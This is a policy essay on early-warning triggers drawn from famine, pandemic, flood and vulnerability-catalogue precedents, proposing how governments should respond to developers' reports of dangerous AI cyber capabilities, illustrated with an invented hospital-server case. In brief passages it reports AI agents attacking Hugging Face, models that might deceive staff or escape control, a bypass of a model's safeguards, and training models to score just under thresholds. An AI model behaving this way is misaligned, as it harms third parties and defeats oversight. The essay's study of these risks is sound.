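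Funding barely changed until the UN declared a famine in two regions on July 20, 2011. Donors had given $309 million to the UN's appeal for Somalia by then, and gave another $316 million in the next month. About 258,000 people died in the famine, and *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* reports that half of them were children under five. *Facing famine* says that deaths had probably peaked before the declaration.

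The famine declaration had in effect become the trigger for donors' money, and it was a terrible one because it came too late. Under the UN's rules, an area is in famine only when, among other things, at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day.

Fear of wasting money was only one reason for the delay. The militant group al-Shabaab controlled most of the affected area and banned many aid agencies, including the World Food Programme (WFP). The WFP had already withdrawn after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Aid workers also feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if any help reached al-Shabaab. The agencies thought donors would refuse to give more money, so they didn't ask for it.

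*The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) argues that agencies need five things to respond in time: a presence in the area, access to the people in need, enough money, the capacity to do the work, and legal protection. A trigger for releasing funds would have supplied only money. That could still have saved many lives, since the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and Islamic charities were able to work in al-Shabaab's territory. The same limit applies to AI. A fund for water companies won't help much if the engineers who could fix their equipment are all busy, or if the companies fear being sued for admitting they are vulnerable.

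### The World Health Organization's alarm

On January 30, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm it could raise under international law. Outside China, there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths. The WHO advised every country to prepare to find cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts.

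Many governments restricted travel from China but did little else for weeks. An independent panel that the WHO set up later called February 2020 a lost month, in which too many countries chose to wait and see. Some began serious preparations only after March 11, when the WHO's director-general called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal force, and by then there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

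The declaration in January didn't oblige any government to buy masks. It left each health minister to decide how much to spend on a disease that might fade away, and ministers had reason to be careful. In 2009 France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against swine flu. The disease turned out to be mild, only about six million people took the vaccine, and critics ridiculed her for the waste. France then let its stock of surgical masks shrink from about a billion to fewer than 120 million by early 2020, probably partly because of the swine flu affair.

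After an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. On January 27, 2020, with only four confirmed cases in the country, officials called in medical companies and asked them to develop a test. They approved the first one on February 4. They still had to decide that the danger was serious, but they didn't have to first argue over whether they were allowed to act.

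### Money released by a forecast

In anticipatory action, a government or aid agency agrees with its funders on a forecast threshold (the trigger), a list of actions and a budget before the flood or drought season begins. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the funders release the money and the work starts, without a new argument about whether the danger is serious enough.

In 2020 the United Nations tried this on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh, as Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe. It worked like this:

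1. Before the floods, the UN's emergency fund set money aside, and the agencies agreed on what each would do and which forecasts would start the work.
2. On July 4, forecasters gave a better than 50% chance that the river would reach a flow expected only once in five years, with ten days' notice. This was the "readiness" trigger. The WFP began phoning people on existing lists of poor households to check their details.
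3. On July 11, the five-day forecast put the water 85 centimetres above the government's danger level. This "activation" trigger committed the WFP to paying.
4. On July 14, the WFP sent the first payments to people's mobile phones. It eventually paid 23,434 households, most of them before the water peaked in their own village.

Each household received 4,500 taka ($53), enough for about two weeks' food, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. The previous year, similar help had arrived about 100 days after the floods peaked.

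The WFP paid through a single company, bKash, so households on the same lists did not get the money if they had no working bKash account. Pople and colleagues used this to compare 6,803 households due to receive money with 2,235 similar ones that were not. Of the households without the payment, 29% said an adult had gone a whole day without food during the flood. Households with the payment were 62% less likely to say so, which implies about 11%. They were also more likely to move people and animals to safety, and they lost fewer goats and sheep.

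Three months later the benefits were modest. About 84% of the paid families had given their children three meals the day before, compared with 80% of the others. Adults ate no better, and the money had no clear effect on how much families borrowed or worked. After five months the other families had caught up on children's meals, but adults in the paid families were now eating better.

The study has several weaknesses. The researchers didn't assign the payments at random, and the paid group was slightly better educated. People reported their hunger during the flood from memory, five months later. Most importantly, no group received the same money just after the flood. The results therefore show that early cash was better than getting nothing for three months, but not that it was better than the same amount a week after the peak. Pople and colleagues found hints that each extra day of notice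 helped, but these weren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether the money itself helped or whether its arrival served as a warning, since only 60% of the unpaid families had heard that a flood was coming. For a government deciding how to act on AI warnings, the speed matters more than the reason the cash worked. The WFP went from a forecast to money in people's hands in ten days because it already had the recipient lists, the payment company and the funds. The accuracy is harder to copy, because nobody can predict a cyberattack as well as forecasters can predict flooding on the Jamuna several days ahead.

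### CISA's repair deadlines

CISA already runs something close to a trigger for software. Its November 2021 directive set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA lists a flaw when it has a standard identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to fix it or reduce the danger. Each listing gives civilian federal agencies a deadline to act. The original directive allowed two weeks for new flaws and six months for older ones, but CISA can shorten this. In July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix equipment that many organisations use for remote access.

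The system spares each agency an argument about whether a flaw is serious. A security manager who wants to shut down a server for repairs on a Friday afternoon doesn't have to persuade her director, because CISA has already decided that the flaw is serious and set a deadline for fixing it.

The security company Bitsight measured the results in 2024 by scanning the internet. Organisations fixed half of the listed flaws within 174 days, but took 621 days to fix half of the others. That gap exaggerates the effect of listing, since CISA lists flaws that people would probably hurry to fix anyway. A better comparison is between federal agencies, which must meet the deadlines, and other organisations, which can read the same catalogue but don't have to act on it. The agencies were 56% more likely to fix flaws on time.

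Deadlines therefore seem to help, but about 60% of the repairs across all organisations still came late. Verizon's figure of 55 days to fix half of such flaws is much shorter than Bitsight's, probably because Verizon's data came from organisations that regularly scan their own systems.

The catalogue's main limitation for AI warnings is that it requires evidence of an attack. If a developer finds in January that its unreleased model can exploit a flaw in a widely used product, the flaw doesn't qualify until criminals have used it. CISA could also list a flaw that has an available fix once a government tester confirms that a frontier model can exploit it. CISA would then have to limit listings to a number agencies can handle, because Mythos alone found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks.

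### If-then commitments

Developers have already set triggers for themselves in their safety policies, through if-then commitments to add certain safeguards or hold back a release if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI its High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind its Critical Capability Levels. These commitments led Anthropic and OpenAI to add biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. But companies can rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

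Governments have made hardly any commitments of this kind for AI. No published rule requires the government to release money for hospitals or send engineers to a water company when the NSA classes a model as "covered".

Mengesha gives several reasons why organisations resist written triggers. A company or ministry that keeps its intentions vague has more room to bargain later. A sensible threshold takes a lot of effort to work out, and a mistake can lead to false alarms, which damage trust, or missed dangers, which do harm. Somebody also has to keep measuring whatever the trigger depends on, and that work is easy to cut in a quiet year.

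But vagueness also causes problems. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was needed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. A hospital deciding whether to pay for backup systems faces similar uncertainty if it can't tell whether its software supplier, its power company and the government will do their parts.

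### Exchanging plans in advance

Mengesha proposes that institutions show one another their planned responses before a crisis, through a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and report gaps and conflicts.

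Suppose that 300 hospitals file plans for an attack on their records software, and each plan begins with a call to the same supplier. The supplier's own plan provides six engineers. Each hospital's plan looks sensible on its own, so somebody has to read all the plans together to notice the shortage. The hospitals could then agree on who gets help first, or pay the supplier to train more people.

Companies might not want rivals or attackers to see their plans, so Mengesha would let the scenarios circulate widely while restricting access to the planned responses. He would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or an advantage in winning government contracts. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A bond could work for companies, but it makes less sense for a government agency, which would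 be paying taxpayers' money back to the government.

Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or interested parties might influence its choices. Organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and everyone might then feel safer than they are. Regular drills would expose some of these plans. He thinks a first version would need only a few scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular drills, and that one country or industry could start without waiting for an international agreement.

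Filing a plan seems worth trying because it costs so little. But it is weaker than the scheme in Bangladesh, where the money was already in place, because an agency that has said publicly it will send engineers still has to find the budget for them.

### Three triggers a government could adopt

The triggers below and their figures are invented. Each trigger has a cheap readiness stage and a more expensive activation stage, as in Bangladesh.

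| | Attacks on common equipment (US) | Hacking by downloadable models (UK) | Help with making viruses (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness trigger | A developer reports that its model took control of a product that at least 500 operators use | A downloadable model finishes UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | A developer can't rule out that its model helps novices make a dangerous virus |
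| Readiness action | Contact the manufacturer and find out who uses the product | List hospitals and water companies with exposed administration pages | Book a laboratory for a trial and get prices for masks |
| Activation trigger | CAISI repeats the result | The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts | In a trial with harmless materials, novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as those with only the internet |
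| Owner | Director of CISA | Head of the NCSC | Head of the national medical stockpile |
| Activation action | Within three days, start sending engineers to small operators to fix or disconnect the product | Within 30 days, pay for urgent repairs at the worst-protected organisations | Within a week, order 200 million masks for health workers |
| Budget | $40 million, or $20,000 each for 2,000 operators | £25 million, or £50,000 each for 500 organisations | $100 million, at 50 cents a mask |

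Each trigger has a single owner, so officials can't pass the decision to one another. The money has to be in an account before the trigger is met, or the owner will spend the first month asking for it. The government should set the thresholds with the cost–loss test and choose actions that are useful even if the feared attack never happens. The masks would help in any pandemic, just as the cash in Bangladesh would have helped poor families in a dry year. Screening DNA orders isn't in the table because it is cheap enough to do without waiting for a trigger.

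Having two stages also makes errors less harmful. A model with a true success rate of 15% has about an 18% chance of reaching 3 successes in 10 attempts by luck. That risk is acceptable if it only leads someone at the NCSC to draw up a list. The same model has only about a 1% chance of reaching 12 in 40, so that result is a much better basis for spending £25 million.

### Bad measurements, gaming and overrides

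A trigger can fail if the data it needs are missing or its conditions are too strict. IFPRI (2023), a food policy research institute, notes that war often prevents people from collecting the data needed to declare a famine, so the declaration comes late in the places most likely to need it. A pandemic insurance scheme that the World Bank launched in 2017 had overly strict conditions. It paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed nearly 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because too few people had died in a second country. For COVID-19, the rules required the outbreak to have lasted at least 12 weeks, and the scheme released about $196 million in April 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world.

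Both triggers depended on harm that had already happened, or on data that might not exist. An AI trigger should use test results wherever possible, and should include a rule for when there aren't any. For example, the readiness stage could start automatically if a developer refuses to let CAISI test a model, so that a refusal can't prevent the trigger from working.

People who gain or lose from a trigger may also try to influence it. *Five levels of famine prevention* notes that national governments often lead assessments of how severe their own food crises are, although they have a stake in the answer. Developers have reasons to test lightly or train a model to score just under a threshold, and a water company might exaggerate its weaknesses to get a grant. The best protection is to assign the measurement to someone who neither sells the model nor receives the money. The government can publish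 the rule, including who pays for what, while keeping the test questions secret and changing them regularly. It can also check a sample of the grants.

Political interference is harder to prevent. In Somalia, donors had strategic reasons for holding back money, and a technical threshold alone wouldn't have changed their minds. Seal and Bailey suggest that donors pay into a shared fund in advance and let agencies draw on it when a warning meets agreed conditions. They expect donors to resist giving up control over where the money goes. A finance ministry would probably resist a standing fund for AI emergencies for the same reason.

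Ministers need some way to stop a trigger, because a rule written two years earlier could otherwise make water companies switch off remote access in the middle of a flood. But the law can still make action the default. The work would go ahead unless a named minister cancelled it in writing within 48 hours, and the minister would have to publish the reasons once it was safe. A minister who cancelled the work could then be blamed for the delay as easily as officials can now be blamed for spending money.

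Triggers for AI will also go out of date faster than triggers for floods, as the rapid progress on the 32-step attack suggests. A government should therefore review each threshold at least every six months and keep the old one in force until it has agreed on a replacement.

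## A notification procedure from test result to preparation

A trigger with funding attached works for a danger that somebody described in advance. Many findings won't exactly match a trigger, so a government also needs a routine for handling whatever a developer sends it. The routine below starts with a precise notice, informs people in tiers and uses an existing fund to pay for urgent work. It also requires a named official to act on the notice or explain in writing why not, which no published rule on frontier models does.

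### Sixty days with an invented flaw

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into the Hollin M2, a fictional server. The server sends dose limits to infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, and an attacker who controlled it could change those limits. About 1,200 American hospitals run 3,000 of these servers. The pumps still work without the server, but nurses then have to enter every setting by hand, which leads to more mistakes. The developer had planned to release the model on day 45.

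| Day | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model takes control of a Hollin M2 in 9 of 12 attempts. The developer restricts use of the model by its own staff and suspends the release date | Developer |
| 1 | The manufacturer, CAISI and CISA receive the full notice | Developer |
| 2 | The director of CISA acknowledges the notice and takes charge | Director of CISA |
| 3 | The manufacturer confirms the flaw and supplies its customer list | Manufacturer |
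| 5 | CAISI repeats the attack in 7 of 10 attempts | CAISI |
| 6 | The director chooses a response level and files a written decision | Director of CISA |
| 7 | Hospitals receive instructions to cut the server off from the internet and the office network | Director of CISA |
| 14 | Replies are due, and state officials start phoning hospitals that haven't answered | Hospitals and state officials |
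| 21 | The manufacturer releases a fix | Manufacturer |
| 30 | Hospitals have isolated or fixed 2,400 servers (80%) | Director of CISA, who reports the figure |
| 45 | The figure is 2,610 (87%), below the agreed 90%, so the developer keeps waiting | Developer |
| 60 | The figure is 2,790 (93%). The developer may release the model, and engineers visit the hospitals with the last 210 servers | Developer and CISA |
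| 90 | The director publishes an account of what everyone did | Director of CISA |

CAISI borrows a server from the manufacturer and writes its own instructions for the model, because rerunning the developer's test could repeat the developer's mistakes. If CAISI had failed to break in, the director should still have recommended the cheapest steps, since the government's testers might have been less skilled. The manufacturer needs until day 21 because a faulty update could stop the pumps. American regulators don't normally have to approve a routine security fix first, which saves some time.

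The director has three response levels. At level 1, the manufacturer prepares a fix and hospitals do nothing yet. At level 2, hospitals isolate the server and install the fix when it arrives. At level 3, they also disconnect the server completely until the fix arrives.

Suppose an attack would cost an unprepared hospital $10 million. Level 2 costs $15,000 per hospital and prevents 70% of the loss, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack in the next two months is above about 0.2%. Level 3 costs another $200,000, mostly in nursing time and dosing errors, and prevents another 25% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 8%. The director estimates 1% and chooses level 2. She writes down that she will move to level 3 if anyone exploits the flaw or reproduces the result with a downloadable model.

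The timetable is probably optimistic, because organisations usually take about 55 days to fix half of their urgent flaws. Money and phone calls help, and isolating a server is quicker than updating it, but some hospitals would need a contractor even to isolate one.

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, has also argued for putting one person in charge. Her 2026 Oman Observer article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, proposes a weekly council of developers and security officials. The council would send its assessment to a senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or go to the president. Easterly says an earlier partnership she built at CISA lacked "cadence and consequence". A weekly council would suit weak signals that nobody can yet interpret, such as several odd incidents at different companies. But once CAISI has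 broken into a hospital server, the director of CISA shouldn't wait for the council's next meeting.

### A duty to act or explain

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a government that receives a developer's report might consult its experts, ask the developer for more information, carry out further tests and recommend changes to standards. These steps are sensible, but an agency could take every one of them and still leave all 3,000 servers exposed.

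Under a duty to act or explain, the director would have 24 hours to acknowledge the notice, five days to decide and 30 days to report on the work. Her decision would name the response level, the people doing the work and their deadlines. If she chose to do nothing, she would have to give her reasons and say what would change her mind. She would send the decision to her agency's inspector general and to the relevant committees of Congress, in confidence if necessary. Hospitals would only have to send a one-page reply saying that they had done the work, would do it by a stated date, or would not do it and why.

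Three existing systems already require written replies.

| | European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Coroners in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Threats to the financial system | Transport accidents | Deaths that could happen again |
| Who must reply | National authorities and EU bodies | The Transportation Secretary | Anyone the coroner thinks could act |
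| Deadline | Set in each recommendation | 90 days | 56 days, unless the coroner extends it |
| Contents of the reply | Action taken, or reasons for inaction | Full, partial or no acceptance, with a timetable or reasons | Action and a timetable, or reasons for inaction |
| Main pressure to reply | The board reports inadequate replies to the European Parliament | Publication and reports to Congress | Publication |

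The European board issues both warnings and recommendations. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), only recommendations must carry a timetable, and only their recipients must justify inaction. In 2016 the board warned several countries about their housing markets. In 2019 it issued recommendations to six of them after finding that they hadn't done enough. According to the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023), by October 2022 three of the six had complied fully, two had largely complied and one had partially complied. Of the recommendations' 18 parts, authorities acted on 13 and did nothing about four, though the assessors accepted their explanation for two of those four. The assessors couldn't judge the last part because it depended on a law that the country concerned hadn't passed.

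That is a good record, but the duty to reply may not fully explain it, because the recommendations also gave more specific instructions than the warnings did. The risks remained high in all six countries, partly because house prices kept rising, so a government can follow a recommendation and still be exposed.

The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) gives a well-explained refusal the same score as full compliance, so a top grade doesn't show that a country did what was recommended. Luxembourg received the top overall grade on the housing recommendations although it had not acted on one of the three parts. This scoring is fair to a finance ministry with a good reason to wait, but it would be a bad way to score hospitals, because a hospital with a good reason for not acting is still exposed to attack.

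The 2026 report also shows how slow the system can be. In December 2021 the board recommended that European financial authorities set up a way to coordinate their response to a major cyberattack. As part of this, it asked supervisors to analyse the obstacles, which they did on time, in July 2025. The assessors graded the analysis "largely compliant" but called it "rather theoretical", because the supervisors had so little experience from exercises or real incidents.

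The American transport board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations either. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* requires the secretary to answer each one within 90 days. The secretary must also report to Congress every year on unfinished or refused recommendations about airlines, and explain any missed deadlines. Under a newer clause of the Code, the board publishes its recommendations and the replies in a free online database.

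Recipients accept most of the NTSB's recommendations. The board's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. But carrying out a recommendation usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, so the board keeps each one open until it judges the action sufficient, as its *Status Explanation* describes.

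Governments can act much faster after a disaster. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An AI developer's notice has to prompt an equally fast response before anyone has died.

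Coroners in England must write a report when an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths. Recipients have a legal deadline to reply, but there is no specific penalty for ignoring a report. Georgia Richards, a researcher who runs an independent tracker of the reports, has found that many have no published reply. Some replies may have been sent but not published, but a legal deadline clearly isn't enough by itself. The Chief Coroner now also publishes a list of recipients who haven't replied.

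The features worth copying are the fixed deadline, the choice between accepting and refusing, the timetable, and the practice of keeping a case open until somebody has checked the work. Publication could be copied only in part, because a list of hospitals that haven't fixed their servers would help attackers. The director could publish national totals immediately and name hospitals once they were safe. The deadlines would have to be shorter, because with 90 days to reply, the director could answer the Hollin notice a month after the model's release. CISA would also need people to make the calls, since it would have to follow up with 1,200 hospitals, while the European board deals with a few dozen authorities.

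### Measures of preparation

A measure of preparation should count changes that would reduce the harm from an attack, rather than briefings. Officials can count briefings on the day they give them, but a briefing may not lead to action. Before the Somali famine of 2011, famine analysts gave more than 50 briefings while funding barely changed.

| Measure | How to calculate it for the Hollin M2 | How it can mislead |
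|---|---|---|
| Share protected | Servers isolated or fixed, divided by all exposed servers | Nobody may have a complete list of servers |
| Time to half | Days from the instructions until hospitals have protected half the servers | Hospitals with good security staff finish first |
| Confirmed share | Of servers that hospitals report as protected, the share that inspectors find protected | Inspectors may visit only hospitals that are easy to reach |
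| Drill time | Minutes from a phone call at night until staff have disconnected the server and checked every pump | Managers may tell staff about the drill beforehand |

The reported share of protected servers depends heavily on how complete the manufacturer's list is. Suppose inspectors find that 15% of Hollin servers aren't on the list because hospitals bought them second-hand. The true total is then about 3,530. If nobody has protected the unlisted servers, the 2,790 protected ones are 79% of the total, rather than the reported 93%. If inspectors also find that one in ten of the servers reported as protected is still exposed, the figure falls to about 71%. The developer would then have to keep waiting after day 60.

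Drill results also need care, because an average can hide a slow hospital. If 19 hospitals disconnect their servers in 30 minutes and one takes ten hours, the average is just under an hour. The director should report how many hospitals finished within an agreed limit, such as one hour, and send help to the one that took ten hours.

Briefing counts still have some use. If only 700 of the 1,200 hospitals have received the instructions, the director knows that distribution has failed before she sees any figures on repairs.

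### Betts on the limits of procedure

Richard Betts would have doubted that a procedure like this could work. In his 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, he argued that the worst failures usually come from the people who use intelligence, not those who collect it. Leaders have to act while the evidence is still ambiguous, and no reorganisation changes that. He also thought each reform had its own drawbacks. Planning for the worst case is expensive and produces false alarms. Giving leaders several competing estimates lets them choose the one they like. Everyone soon ignores an official whose job is to disagree. New procedures also decay when nothing happens for a few years. Betts ended by recommending some tolerance for disaster.

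CAISI can confirm the Hollin flaw by repeating the attack, but no laboratory can test the director's 1% estimate. If the true chance is 0.1%, she has made hospitals spend $18 million unnecessarily, and if it is 10%, she should have told them to disconnect their servers. Writing the estimate down lets other people challenge it and makes it easier for her to revise, but doesn't make it more accurate.

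The procedure would also create new problems, as Betts expected. A five-day deadline could lead to hasty decisions or standard excuses, and a single official may be ill or have poor judgement. Naming a deputy and allowing provisional decisions would help a little with both problems. To slow the procedure's decay, Congress could let it expire after three years unless an outside review recommended keeping it.

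Betts was right about ambiguity, but much of what went wrong in 2026 wasn't ambiguous. By late May, volunteers who maintain open-source software had fixed only 14% of the confirmed flaws they knew about. Money and deadlines can help with that kind of failure, even if they don't help anyone predict an attacker's plans.

### Too many notices

If every worrying test result started a five-day clock, the director would soon have too many forms to read before signing them. O'Brien and colleagues expected their proposed coordinating office to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. If 1,000 arrived and 5% started the clock, the director would receive 50 notices a year. If each notice stayed open for 60 days, about eight would be open at any time, which seems manageable. If 20% of reports started the clock, about 33 would be open at once, and she would need several deputies.

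The clock should therefore start only when a model has taken control of or disabled a product that at least 500 operators use. Other flaws would go straight to the manufacturer or to Gold Eagle. These conditions would exclude a serious flaw in equipment that only 50 hospitals use, so the director should be able to start the clock herself.

Developers might still send too many notices, since a company that has warned about everything is harder to blame. CISA could publish the share of each developer's notices that CAISI confirmed. Hospitals would be partly protected because they would hear only about equipment on their own lists.

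### Developers that steer priorities or sell the remedy

Developers may use warnings to shape what governments worry about. Trent (2026) charges in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic's talk of slowing "the frontier" protects it from competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse the company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

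In the Hollin case, the developer's motives matter less because CAISI repeats the test, the director chooses the response and the manufacturer supplies the fix. If hospitals want an AI model to look for similar flaws, CISA should let several developers compete for the work.

Replication can confirm only what a developer has reported. A company might search hard for flaws in hospital equipment, because finding them makes its model seem impressive, but put much less effort into checking whether the model deceives the company's own staff. Public spending would then reflect the company's interests even if every notice were accurate. CAISI could reserve perhaps a third of its testing time for dangers that no developer has reported. That would reduce the problem, but developers would still have more staff and earlier access to the models.

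### When warning costs the company

A government may restrict or punish a company that tells it about a danger. The closest example is the export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #173*, Amazon told the government about a way around one model's safeguards, and officials complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't taken the matter seriously enough. So the government wasn't punishing Anthropic for its own warning, but other developers saw how much a company could lose when officials learned of a weakness.

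Suppose a developer thinks reporting a flaw carries a 20% chance of a shutdown that would cost $500 million, for an expected cost of $100 million. Staying silent carries a 5% chance of being discovered and fined $1 billion, for an expected cost of $50 million. A developer that considers only money will stay silent. If the government can credibly reduce the chance of a shutdown after a report to 5%, the expected cost of reporting falls to $25 million, which is less than the expected cost of silence.

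Aviation has a useful precedent. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if it wasn't a crime and didn't cause an accident. A similar rule could prevent the government from penalising a developer solely because of what it disclosed in a notice, unless the developer had acted recklessly. The government could still restrict a model too dangerous to leave in use, but it would have to give written reasons and set a date for the restriction to expire.

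Kolt and colleagues propose a smaller incentive, under which only developers who contribute reports would receive risk information from the others. This may matter to a company that wants to know whether its model has a problem another developer has reported.

The Hollin procedure also discourages reporting, because a developer that reports has to wait while a competitor that never tested for the ability can release its model. CAISI should therefore test comparable unreleased models for the same ability and ask their developers to wait on the same terms. Under current law, it would need their cooperation.

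### Delaying the release as well

A developer could send an excellent notice on day 1, release the model on day 45 with 390 servers still exposed, and claim to have done its duty. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a related complaint about Amodei's earlier support for starting with transparency laws. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, as he estimated, governments may not have time to collect information before regulating. Amodei has since argued that governments should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards.

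On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and might extend the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

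Some coverage described the six weeks as a delay in release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of some new models until it could improve its classifiers, the software that detects misuse, and had limited its employees' use of another model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

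These pauses deal with problems that a warning to hospitals would do almost nothing to solve, such as a stolen model or one that escapes its developer's control. But the November announcement didn't tell any hospital which equipment to repair, so the delay gave hospitals more time but nothing new to do. Even if everyone spent six weeks on repairs, more than half of urgent flaws would remain open at the usual speed of patching.

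Delay also has drawbacks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete halt partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to hurt the company much, though other news may have affected the price. A year's delay would do more harm than a six-week one.

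There is also a case for developers waiting before they use a new model internally. According to Nolan, Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, which is long enough for CAISI to repeat the Hollin test but not for the manufacturer to release a fix.

The Hollin developer could release the model publicly only after hospitals had protected at least 90% of the servers and CAISI had tried and failed to bypass the release version's safeguards. After 90 days, the director would have to justify any further wait in writing every month, so that a few slow hospitals couldn't delay the release indefinitely. Existing American law gives her no clear power to impose these conditions, so the developer would have to agree to them or Congress would have to pass a law. In the example,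 waiting from day 45 to day 60 protects another 180 servers, mainly because state officials spend those two weeks phoning hospitals.
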